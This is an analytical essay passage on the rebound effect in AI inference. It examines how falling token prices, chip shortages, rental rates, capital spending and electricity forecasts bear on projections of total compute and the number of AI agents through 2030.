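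Outside the company, more of the growth comes from new users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and it grew fastest among people who were not software developers. More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Johnston and several co-authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in showing rapid adoption, but they could use its internal records.

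OpenAI's median researcher uses about 3,000 times as much AI as the median business in Ramp's data buys per employee, though OpenAI's figure is at list prices and Ramp's is what firms pay. If even a small share of office workers used agents as those researchers do, those workers would account for most token use. Lower prices make such use more affordable, but people first need suitable work and an easy way to check the results.

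## What happens to total compute and electricity when chips are scarce?

Longer runs and more agents need chips, and cloud companies were short of them for most of 2026. When customers are queueing for chips, any chip time freed by an efficiency gain is used by the next customer. Total compute therefore stays at what the installed chips can deliver, whatever the elasticity of demand, and the efficiency gain results in more tokens. The textbook rebound calculation does not account for such shortages. It is based on cases where the resource a buyer no longer needs goes unused, as when a household with a better boiler burns less gas.

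While the shortage lasts, the gain therefore saves no compute, and the rebound ratio is exactly 1. Elasticity affects total compute only later, through decisions about how many chips to add.

### When every chip is busy

Suppose 1,000 chips each produce a million tokens an hour, and sellers charge $3 per million. At that price customers want 1.5 billion tokens an hour, but the chips can produce only 1 billion, so sellers ration them with usage limits and waiting lists. Better software then raises output by 30 percent. Sellers deliver 1.3 billion tokens an hour at the same price, and each chip earns $3.90 an hour instead of $3. This increase in use doesn't depend on the elasticity of demand, because the waiting customers were already willing to pay $3 per million.

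Once the queue is gone, sellers have to cut the price to sell more, and they will usually do so rather than leave idle the chips they have already paid for. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum power of a server with eight Nvidia H100 or H200 chips at 10.2 kilowatts, plus about 12 percent for cooling and other overheads. That is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Parekh (2026), in the investment newsletter *AI*, gives the market rent for an H200 in late November 2026 as $6.53 an hour. At any rent much above 11 cents an hour, an owner is better off running the chip than switching it off. When demand weakens, rents can therefore fall a long way before total compute does.

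Chips freed by more efficient inference can also go to other work. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a 2022 breakdown from Facebook in which inference took 70 percent of the power used for AI, training 20 percent and experiments 10 percent. If inference became twice as efficient and users wanted no more of it, 35 percent of the company's AI capacity would become available. The company could then more than double its training and experiments without buying more chips. The breakdown is old and includes models that recommend posts, so today's shares may be quite different.

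### From cheaper tokens to new chips

With no queue, the effect of an efficiency gain on construction runs through these steps:

1. Each chip produces g times as many tokens. Because the chips stay busy, sellers have g times as many tokens to sell.
2. The price falls until buyers take them all. With elasticity e, that requires a g^(1/e)-fold fall.
3. Revenue per chip-hour is multiplied by g ÷ g^(1/e), or g^(1−1/e). It rises if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1.
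4. AI companies will pay more rent for a chip that earns more, so chip rents follow revenue per chip.
5. Investors compare the rents they expect over a chip's life with the cost of buying, housing and powering it. Higher rents lead them to order more chips. Lower rents lead them to order fewer and to leave some old ones unreplaced.
6. The change in capacity moves token prices and rents until rents again match costs. By then total compute is g^(e−1) times its old level.

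The table follows the 1,000 chips through a doubling of efficiency, assuming that there is no queue at the start and that $3 an hour exactly covers the cost of a chip. The last step gives the same result as the textbook formula, which applies after investors have had time to adjust.

| | Before | After, e = 0.7 | After, e = 1 | After, e = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour, same chips | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
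| Price per million tokens | $3.00 | $1.11 | $1.50 | $1.76 |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $3.00 | $2.23 | $3.00 | $3.52 |
| Number of chips in the long run | 1,000 | 812 | 1,000 | 1,231 |

Token use doubles immediately in all three cases, so a forecaster watching only tokens could not tell the cases apart. The price and the revenue per chip differ from the start, but the number of chips may take years to change.

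A demand shift can also hide the difference in revenue. At an elasticity of 0.7, demand needs to grow only 23 percent at unchanged prices to keep revenue per chip at $3 after the doubling. Builders would then have no reason to cut back, even though demand is inelastic.

The margin between rents and construction costs also matters, and it depends heavily on contract length. On October 21, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AI infrastructure costs about $50 million per megawatt and earns $40 million per megawatt a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared these figures with chip owners' disclosures. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, does earn about $40 million per megawatt on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts pay only $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year, while construction costs spread over five years are $8.6 million to $11.4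 million a year.

An owner earning $40 million could easily absorb the 26 percent fall in revenue per chip that the table shows for inelastic demand. On a five-year contract at $13.45 million, the average for the cloud company Nscale, the same fall would leave $10 million, which is within the range of the construction cost alone. Short-term rents overstate the incentive to build because chips last for years and banks care about the income over the whole period.

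Interest can take much of that income. Fortune (2026) reports that CoreWeave's revenue rose 112 percent to $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the company lost $626 million after paying $640 million in net interest. When borrowing costs more, a new chip has to earn more rent, so construction can slow even while demand is strong.

### How much capacity did builders add in 2026?

Dubach reports that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle came to $560 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. They spent $230 billion of that in the third quarter, almost four times as much as two years earlier.

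The four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts that at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. They had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans imply spending roughly $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third.

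In October, Microsoft lowered its plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A forecaster could easily mistake such a cut for a sign of weak demand.

Growth in spending also overstates growth in compute when equipment gets more expensive. Memory prices rose steeply in early 2026, and server makers then raised their own prices by much more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. As a result, some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which worsened the shortage and pushed up rents for a reason unrelated to cheaper tokens.

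Chip shipments give a more direct measure. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June of 10.1 million AI chips shipped in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Estimating growth in the installed stock from these figures requires a guess at how many older chips are still working. Nvidia alone shipped roughly 6 million in 2023 and 2024, so 6 million to 12 million from all makers is a reasonable range. The stock would then have grown 1.7- to 2-fold in 2026. Compute would have grown faster than the number of chips, because newer chips do more work. But a chip adds no compute until somebody installs it in a building with enough power.

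Token use grew much faster than this, rising 4.6-fold in a year in Google's sales to software developers and 44-fold between January and November on OpenRouter. Most of that growth must have come from using less compute per token, partly by running smaller models and reusing stored text, or from moving chips from other work.

### Do rising rents show that demand is elastic?

Older chips became more expensive in this shortage, although they normally lose value as better ones arrive. Nvidia's Ampere chips date from about 2020, and were followed by Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and then Blackwell (the B200 and B300). According to PC Gamer, CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee said the company's Ampere prices rose during 2025 while its Hopper prices stayed within about 10 percent. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026, and by March SemiAnalysis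 found that renting Hopper chips was becoming impossible.

By November, rents at specialist chip-rental companies were 48 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Tunguz, who cites Silicon Data's figures for Hopper and Ampere chips. CoreWeave was raising prices by 30 to 50 percent when leases came up for renewal.

Executives described the same shortage. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai called his company "supply constrained". By October Amazon's cloud business had reported that it was sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Both companies want investors to believe that demand is strong, so their statements are weaker evidence of a shortage than the higher rents on old chips.

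Parekh uses the shortage to test the Jevons paradox. B200 rental prices rose 48 percent between late August and late November (coincidentally the same figure as Silicon Data's), while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent. He reads this as short-term evidence that cheaper AI raises demand for chips.

In the six steps above, rents rise after an efficiency gain if demand is elastic, but they also rise if demand grows for other reasons. Silicon Data put the rise in rents at 48 percent over a year. If installed compute doubled over the same year, the compute needed per task fell threefold, and rents moved in line with revenue per chip, then use would have grown even if prices had not changed. That growth would be 2.4-fold with an elasticity of 1.3 and 3.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.7. Agents improved so much in 2026 that either is believable, so the rise in rents leaves the elasticity almost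 as uncertain as before.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that because chip rents are rising while token prices fall, the industry's costs exceed what it can charge by a growing amount. That doesn't follow from the two prices alone, because compute per token can also fall. If rents rise 48 percent in a year and compute per token falls by two-thirds, the chip cost of a token falls by about half, so token prices can also halve without reducing the margin.

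Phillips's argument is stronger for the autumn. Rents rose 48 percent and the average price fell 49 percent in three months, so Anthropic would have needed to cut compute per token 2.9-fold to keep its margin. A cut that large normally takes about a year. Its margin probably shrank, unless the average price fell mainly because customers chose smaller models or reread more stored text.

Scarcity can also lead sellers to reserve chips for the customers who pay most. In July Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Tunguz expects customers priced out of the best models to move to cheaper ones, so total chip-hours keep growing. While every chip is busy, that total grows only as fast as companies install chips, whichever models customers choose.

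### The fall in rents since October

Chip rental prices began to drop in the autumn, and by the end of November investors were worried about a glut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". The figures below come from Parekh and from 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

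| Rent | Change |
|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips | Down 30–40% within weeks |
| SpaceX's small clusters of Blackwell chips | From $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12 |
| B200 and B300 leases of three to five years signed by the start-up Featherless AI | 20% below the October average |
| B300, index of actual rentals | Down 24% since mid-October |
| H200, same index | Down 16% from its recent peak |
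| B200, same index | Down about 9% since early November |

The multi-year contracts matter most for future compute because they determine whether a new data centre can recover its cost. A 30 to 40 percent fall in price would reduce a contract from $13.45 million per megawatt to between $8.1 million and $9.4 million, at or below the construction cost in most cases. SpaceX's price cut is less alarming because its new price for small customers is about what large ones such as Google already paid, and Elon Musk said that rents for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

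If nothing else had changed, falling rents after a year of efficiency gains would suggest inelastic demand. But a new US rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, which freed those chips for other customers. 财联社 also blames higher financing costs and delays in building data centres. A company that can't get a powered building can't use more servers, so unsold chips can pile up while cloud customers wait for capacity.

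Some buyers seem to have ordered too much. Brokers told The Information that a number of AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Those H200s equal only 0.3 percent of the chips JPMorgan expected to be shipped in 2026, and Anthropic may simply be replacing them with newer ones.

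Lower rents will take time to reduce compute. Suppliers have already built or sold many of the chips due in 2027, and owners will run them as long as the rent covers the electricity. A glut would therefore first mean more compute at lower rents, and construction would slow a year or more later.

### What data-centre electricity can and can't show

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. Rottenberg and colleagues, who report the figure, note that annual growth rose to about 12 percent starting in 2017. At that rate, use would have more than doubled by 2024.

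This growth is a poor measure of AI inference, because data centres also store files, stream video and run ordinary software. Estimates of AI's share vary widely. According to the agency, this is because operators find it hard to separate AI from other work and publish little data on each type, and because researchers define AI differently. If AI used 15 percent of data centre electricity and its use rose by half, the total would rise by only 7.5 percent, so changes in other uses could easily hide a large rebound in AI.

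Capital spending gives a rough idea of how much electricity use will grow. At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, $720 billion would pay for about 14 gigawatts, which would use 126 terawatt-hours if run at full power all year. That equals 30 percent of all data-centre electricity in 2024. The real addition from these four companies will probably be smaller, because some of the money goes to offices, warehouses, other equipment and data centres that won't open until later, and some chips replace old ones.

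Capacity in gigawatts is the most power that equipment can draw at once, so it overstates use when equipment is partly idle. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a McKinsey estimate of about 60 gigawatts for the world's data centres in 2023. Data centres drawing that much power all year would have used 526 terawatt-hours, well above the agency's figure for 2024.

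### Less energy per query, more energy in total

Environmental studies often pair a fall in energy per query with a rise in a company's total, usually with Google as the example. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by Google's median text prompt fell 33-fold in a year, but Schön and colleagues report that the company's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019. Rottenberg and colleagues put the increase at 54 percent. Meta's AI systems, mentioned earlier, show the same pattern.

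Emissions are a poor substitute for electricity use in this comparison. Companies can lower the emissions they report by buying renewable energy certificates, even if they use more power. The five-year increase at Google also began three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of it.

When chips are scarce, you could not tell even from exact electricity figures whether an efficiency gain raised electricity use. A busy chip draws about the same power however many tokens it produces. Suppose a company doubles the tokens per chip-hour and opens 50 percent more data-centre capacity in the same year. It serves three times as many tokens, energy per token halves, and total electricity use rises by 50 percent. These numbers are the same whether the company built the new capacity because of the efficiency gain or had signed the contracts two years earlier, but the gain raised electricity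 use only in the first case.

Google's figures leave the same doubt. The number of tokens it processed each month rose about 49-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. If the 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt covers the same period, and energy per token fell as much, total electricity for these tokens rose about 1.5-fold (49 ÷ 33). The rebound ratio would be 1.5 if use would have stayed flat without the efficiency gains, but only 0.12 if use would have grown tenfold without them.

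But tenfold growth at the old efficiency would have needed ten times the electricity, and Google could hardly have obtained that much in a year. Brookes's objection to the usual way of calculating energy savings applies here too. If Google could have raised its AI electricity use only 1.5-fold with or without the efficiency gains, the gains did not change its electricity use that year, and the ratio is 1. A later backfire would depend on whether the gains led Google to build more than it would have otherwise.

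Higher use can also reduce energy per query. Jegham and colleagues estimate energy per query by dividing a server's power among the eight requests they assume it handles at once. If traffic grows and the server handles sixteen at the same speed, energy per query halves without any new technology. A company with fast-growing traffic would then report less energy per query and more energy in total, even if nobody had responded to a lower price.

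Jegham and colleagues describe a "growing paradox" in which AI becomes cheaper and faster while its adoption drives disproportionate use of resources. As evidence, they estimate that a short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o uses 0.42 watt-hours, and that 700 million queries a day would use about as much electricity as 35,000 US homes. This estimate shows roughly how large the load is, but it covers only one level of efficiency and use. To find a rebound, they would need to know how many queries people would have sent to a less efficient model.

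Schön and colleagues are more cautious about Google and Microsoft. They say that growth in computing demand could outpace efficiency gains, which is true and a good reason to worry about emissions, but it doesn't mean that the efficiency gains cause the growth. Construction plans would provide better evidence. If companies raised their planned capacity soon after an unexpected efficiency gain, and the companies best placed to use the gain raised it most, that would support backfire. Energy per query and total electricity use can't provide that comparison, even if companies report them accurately.

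## How can the rebound ratio be used to forecast compute and agents?

The elasticity behind the rebound ratio is more useful for forecasting total compute than the ratio itself. The ratio can't produce a forecast on its own because it leaves out growth from better models or new customers. A forecaster can combine the elasticity with estimates of prices, demand and chip supply, then calculate the ratio at the end to see whether efficiency saved any compute.

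### From a price fall to a number of agents

Suppose that over a year the price of a token falls G-fold and the compute it needs falls r-fold. The market elasticity is e, and use would have grown D-fold at unchanged prices. Then

growth in tokens = D × G^e

growth in spending = D × G^e ÷ G

growth in compute = D × G^e ÷ r

A forecast goes through seven steps.

1. Choose the total. An investor usually wants spending, a chipmaker compute and a grid operator electricity.
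2. Choose a price that holds quality constant, not the average price paid.
3. Set a range for the market elasticity. Below 1 is sensible for the next few months, and 0.5 to 1.5 for several years ahead.
4. Add the demand shift, preferably from a period when prices were roughly level.
5. Convert tokens to compute.
6. Compare the result with the chips that will be available. If there are too few, raise the price until demand fits.
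7. Divide the tokens that agents use by the tokens an agent uses per hour.

Converting tokens to compute is harder than the formula suggests, because some tokens need far more compute than others. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many output tokens per second Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The estimate is 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long agent run. Output falls because the model has to process all the input before it starts writing, and then read the data it stored about that input for every token it writes.

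Counting input tokens too shrinks the gap from fortyfold to threefold. The chips would handle about 180 billion tokens a second in total with short requests and 65 billion with long ones. Epoch AI also treats every request as new, but agents mostly reread stored text, so the chips could probably serve more agents than this.

Price data can help convert token counts into compute, because forecasters can calculate the compute per token from the token's price, the seller's margin and the cost of compute. Tunguz lists chip rents, token prices and the leading developers' gross margins among the numbers to watch in 2027.

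The check against chip supply requires an estimate of how many chips run inference. If the total stock grows 2.5-fold and inference's share rises from 40 to 50 percent, compute for inference grows 3.1-fold. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will take more than half of AI compute by 2030. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, expects the share of compute that a leading developer uses to serve customers to fall from 30 percent in 2025 to 13 percent in late 2027, as its own research takes a larger share. These forecasts differ less than they appear to, because much of that research also consists of running models. But only the chips that serve customers limit the tokens customers can buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this split for five large developers.

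A model's speed limits how many tokens an agent can produce per agent-hour. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 output tokens a second. An agent writing continuously at that speed would produce 126,000 tokens an hour, or fewer if it had to wait for tests to run. Epoch AI estimates from Meta's reported use that the company's staff averaged about 1 million output tokens each per day. This is equivalent to one agent per employee writing continuously for about eight hours at 35 tokens a second.

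### One illustrative year

The table assumes that the price falls 5.04-fold, as in the earlier example, with a 3-fold reduction from using less compute per token and the rest from cheaper chips and thinner margins. It also assumes that demand doubles for reasons other than price, chips are plentiful, agents' share of tokens stays the same, and the number of tokens used per agent-hour doubles.

| | e = 0.7 | e = 1.1 | e = 2 |
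|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6.2-fold | 11.9-fold | 51-fold |
| Compute | 2.1-fold | 4.0-fold | 17-fold |
| Spending | 1.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 10-fold |
| Agent-hours | 3.1-fold | 5.9-fold | 25-fold |
| Rebound ratio of the efficiency gain | 0.58 | 1.17 | 4.0 |

At an elasticity of 0.7, the rebound is only partial, but total compute still doubles. The efficiency gain does save compute, since total compute would have grown 2.9-fold without it. A forecaster who predicted a fall in total compute because the rebound was partial would have been badly wrong.

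The column for an elasticity of 2 is outside the range the evidence supports. A forecaster would get similar figures by treating OpenRouter's apparent elasticity of 2.1 as the true elasticity and then adding a demand shift, which counts the shift twice.

Now suppose inference can get only 2.5 times as much compute. That is close to the current pace, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With each token needing a third of the compute, the chips can produce 7.5 times as many tokens. At an elasticity of 1.1, buyers would want 11.9 times as many if the price fell 5.04-fold. The price has to stay high enough to hold them to 7.5, so

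2 × G^1.1 = 7.5, which gives G = 3.3

The price therefore falls about 3.3-fold instead of 5.04-fold. Nearly all of this drop comes from using less compute per token. Chip owners and AI companies keep most of the gains that buyers would otherwise have received from cheaper chips and thinner margins.

If owners run every chip whatever it earns, token use grows 7.5-fold at any elasticity, and the elasticity affects only prices and spending.

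| Elasticity | Fall in price | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.6-fold | 7.5-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 1.1 | 3.3-fold | 7.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2 | 1.9-fold | 7.5-fold | 3.9-fold |

Whether chips are the limit depends on how one measures their capacity. Epoch AI's list of chip research includes an estimate that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips have improved even more than computing power. If inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, the chips in the example could produce 13.8 times as many tokens. Buyers want only 11.9 times as many, so there would be no shortage.

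In the version where compute can grow only 2.5-fold, agent-hours grow 3.75-fold. A market that starts the year with 1 million agent-hours a day, or about 42,000 agents running around the clock, ends it with 3.75 million, or about 156,000 agents. If agents' share of all tokens also rose from 40 to 60 percent, agent-hours would grow 5.6-fold.

Agent-hours can also be a misleading measure of work. If tokens per hour double because the model writes twice as fast, an agent can finish the same job in half the time, but it may finish no sooner if they double because each agent has more to read.

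### Which input matters most?

In the case where the elasticity is 1.1 and chips are plentiful, total compute grows 4.0-fold. The next table changes one input to that case at a time.

| Input | Range | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Demand shift | None to 6-fold | 2.0- to 11.9-fold |
| Elasticity | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |
| Fall in compute per token | 3.6-fold to 1.8-fold | 3.3- to 6.6-fold |
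| Fall in price | 3-fold to 5-fold | 2.2- to 3.9-fold |

The demand shift and the elasticity matter most. Which of the two matters more is uncertain, because the sixfold upper limit on the demand shift comes from a rough guess about OpenRouter, which has probably grown faster than the whole market. If the limit were fourfold, the elasticity would matter slightly more.

The elasticity and the demand shift should not vary independently if they come from the same data. OpenRouter's 44-fold growth in tokens in 2026, with prices down 5.9-fold, fits an elasticity of 0.7 with a 12.7-fold demand shift, but it also fits an elasticity of 1.4 with a 3.7-fold shift. If prices fell 5.9-fold again over the next ten months and the demand shift repeated, both pairs would predict another 44-fold rise, so a poor estimate of the elasticity would matter little. If prices only halved, the first pair would predict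 21-fold growth and the second 10-fold.

Forecasting with a raw elasticity that doesn't allow for the demand shift is much riskier. Tunguz reports that a 1 percent fall in price brings 6.8 percent more tokens on OpenRouter. Applying that elasticity to the worked year's 5.04-fold price fall gives 60,000-fold growth in tokens.

Errors also compound over time. If the price fell for three years at the rate in the worked example, it would drop 128-fold, and elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5 would then give totals 128 times apart. Chip supply is easier to predict. If compute grows between 2.25- and 3.4-fold a year, the highest total after three years is only about 3.4 times the lowest. A forecast based on price response is therefore most useful for a year or so, and a longer forecast is better based on chip supply.

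### A test on OpenRouter's latest four weeks

OpenRouter's elasticity reading for the second quarter of 2026 was 5.5. In the latest four weeks of its data, the average price fell 28 percent. A forecaster who knew about that fall in advance and applied the reading would have predicted that tokens would grow about sixfold if the elasticity is a ratio of logarithms, or 2.5-fold if it is a ratio of percentages. EconoTimes reports that they rose 39 percent. Spending would have grown 4.4-fold or 1.8-fold under the same forecasts, but it stayed flat.

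The forecast fails because most of the growth behind the second-quarter reading probably had causes other than price, such as new customers and better models. Scaling that growth up for a steeper price fall assumes that these would also arrive faster, and there is no reason to expect that.

Separating the price response from the demand shift gives a much better forecast. An elasticity of 0.8 and a demand shift of 60 percent a quarter, the illustrative values used earlier to explain OpenRouter's readings, would predict 50 percent growth over the four weeks. This doesn't prove that the values are right, because they were chosen to resemble the readings for the whole year. A fair test would fix both values now and compare the forecast with data from the first quarter of 2027.

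EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives monthly figures for large AI models that allow a similar check. The average price fell 39 percent between October and November. The second-quarter ratio predicts that use would grow 15-fold if the ratio is calculated with logarithms, or 3.1-fold if it is calculated with percentages. Use actually rose 79 percent, or about 1.8-fold. OpenRouter's third-quarter ratio of 1.6 predicts 2.2-fold growth, which is still too high but far closer.

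Even a good fit to OpenRouter's data would be little evidence of how casual users behave because, as Kedrosky points out, its customers are mostly developers and others who want to be at the frontier.

### Published forecasts mostly start from chips

In its compute-crunch forecast of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated supply by counting chips and working out what they could produce, and projected that supply would grow 3.4-fold a year. It projected demand by extrapolating past use. Google's token volume and one estimate of the world total had both been growing about tenfold a year, so Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was near, especially for agents with long inputs.

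Epoch AI wants to compare supply with demand at a fixed price and model size, but admits that its demand figures don't hold either constant. If prices fell 5.04-fold while use grew tenfold, demand at a fixed price would have grown 3.2-fold with an elasticity of 0.7, but only 1.7-fold with an elasticity of 1.1. Model size matters even more. If each token needs a third of the compute, tenfold growth in tokens requires 3.3 times as much compute, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects chips to provide. The predicted shortage therefore depends on buyers wanting large models and long inputs, which agents tend to need.

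The top of Epoch AI's range for demand is better read as a ceiling. It assumes that all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would use $300 of tokens a day, the limit reportedly given to some Apple engineers. That gives 4 billion output tokens a second and, over 250 working days, would cost more than $1 trillion a year.

The forecast has a mixed record so far. Epoch AI predicted that the best models would get more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones. Over the next six months, developers launched more expensive top models, and average prices roughly halved. But chip rents began to fall in October, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting shortage.

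Dean's April 2025 forecast starts with chip production, which advanced packaging and fast memory limit to growth of about 1.65-fold a year. Chip efficiency improves about 1.35-fold a year. Together these give compute growth of 2.25-fold a year, to the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips and 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027. The calculation does not include the response of demand to price.

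Dean forecast that the stock of AI chips would reach the equivalent of 18 million H100s and 15 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* later counted more than 15 million, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts their power needs at over 10 gigawatts. Dean therefore somewhat overestimated both, though the two counts define a chip's performance differently. Dean underestimated growth, expecting the stock to double in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would end the year at about 39 million, close to Dean's forecast of 40 million.

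The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute growth was mostly on pace and that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. The scenario's revenue figure for OpenAI, $18 billion, was slightly below the actual $20 billion, but participants in a separate forecasting survey predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. This is some evidence that supply, measured by compute, is easier to forecast than demand, measured by revenue, but it covers only one year.

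Dean also gives one of the few detailed forecasts of agent numbers. By the end of 2027, a leading company would have 15 million H100-equivalents and use 6 percent of them to run AI researchers. How many agents this supports depends on their speed. On 1,000 of the inference chips Dean imagines for 2027, the company could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Dean chooses speeds between these and forecasts 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. Because each agent also gets faster, total output grows 3.7-fold while the number of agents doubles.

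These agent numbers are much less reliable than the chip numbers. Dean calls the split of compute between uses a best guess, and elsewhere gives the late-2027 figure as about 1 million copies. The numbers also depend on AI speeding up its own development as the scenario describes. They cover only one company's researchers, so they can't be used to forecast how many agents customers will run.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. These rates are a poor guide to global growth, because a company can outgrow the global chip stock by taking a larger share of it, which the market as a whole can't do.

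### Electricity to 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, as reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's forecasts also depend partly on supply. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that near-term server shipments were a key input to the agency's first forecast, published in 2025.

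That forecast was 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Steady growth between the two would have given about 476 in 2025, so actual use that year was 2 percent above the path. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* takes the small revision to 950 as a sign that the boom is holding steady. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) instead points to shortages of turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory, which hold back growth that might otherwise be faster. The small revision is therefore consistent with either unchanged demand or higher demand that supply can't meet.

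The IEA describes the forces behind a rebound in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. It reports that power per AI task is falling at a rate without precedent in energy history, while more people use AI and agents need more power. It expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. But new users and new agents can come from lower prices or from better models, and the IEA's total doesn't show how much each contributes. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* (not the paper on taxing tokens) that the projected doubling is consistent with a rebound effect, but that nobody can yet firmly establish cause. A projection that relies on server shipments is weak evidence of how users respond to price.

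The IEA's projected tripling of electricity use is hard to reconcile with the current growth in chips. Dean expects the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall about 18 percent a year. At that rate, three times the electricity would run about eight times the compute in 2030. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase nearly a hundredfold over the same period. Either growth in compute slows sharply before 2030 or the IEA's figure is much too low.

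Some forecasts are far higher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws on an AI Futures Project estimate that global AI compute will reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. That much compute, running at full power all year, would use 3,800 terawatt-hours, four times what the IEA expects from all data centres worldwide. A report with Epoch AI, covered by Modern Power Systems, is closer to the IEA's forecast. It projects that US AI capacity will rise from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examines what would happen if current trends in compute, investment and energy continued.

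The lower figures seem more believable for 2030, because grid connections and power plants take years to build and because Dean expects wafer shortages to slow chip production after 2027. Extrapolation has also produced forecasts that were far too high before, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2007 warning that data-centre electricity use would double.

| Forecast | Starting point | Response to price | Record so far |
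|---|---|---|---|
| Inference capacity up 3.4-fold a year | Chip supply | None | Computing power up 2.6-fold, agent capacity 4.6-fold |
| Token demand up about 10-fold a year | Past use | Mixed in with other growth | Too early to judge |
| 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 | Chip production | None | Somewhat high for 2025, about right for 2026 |
| 600,000 AI researchers at one company in late 2027 | Chip supply and a guess at its use | None | Not yet due |
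| 950 terawatt-hours for all data centres in 2030 | Server shipments and supply bottlenecks | Not separated from other growth | 2 percent low for 2025 |
| Over 50 gigawatts of US AI capacity by 2030 | Past trends in model scale | None | Not yet due |

### Decisions that depend on these forecasts

Power planning is the clearest case. The IEA warns that the growth of data centres will be sensitive to financing and to expected returns on AI, so energy planners need to follow the economics of AI as well as the technology. In the worked year, raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 1.1 nearly doubles the compute that buyers want. Europe 2031 uses its forecast to argue that a continent with a meaningful share of the world's AI compute is harder to cut off from AI models. Raza and colleagues want developers to report the energy and water use of every model derived from an open one, because savings on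 each run don't guarantee a lower total. The rebound in inference matters much less for rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so a rule with that threshold would cover many more models even if inference prices stopped falling.

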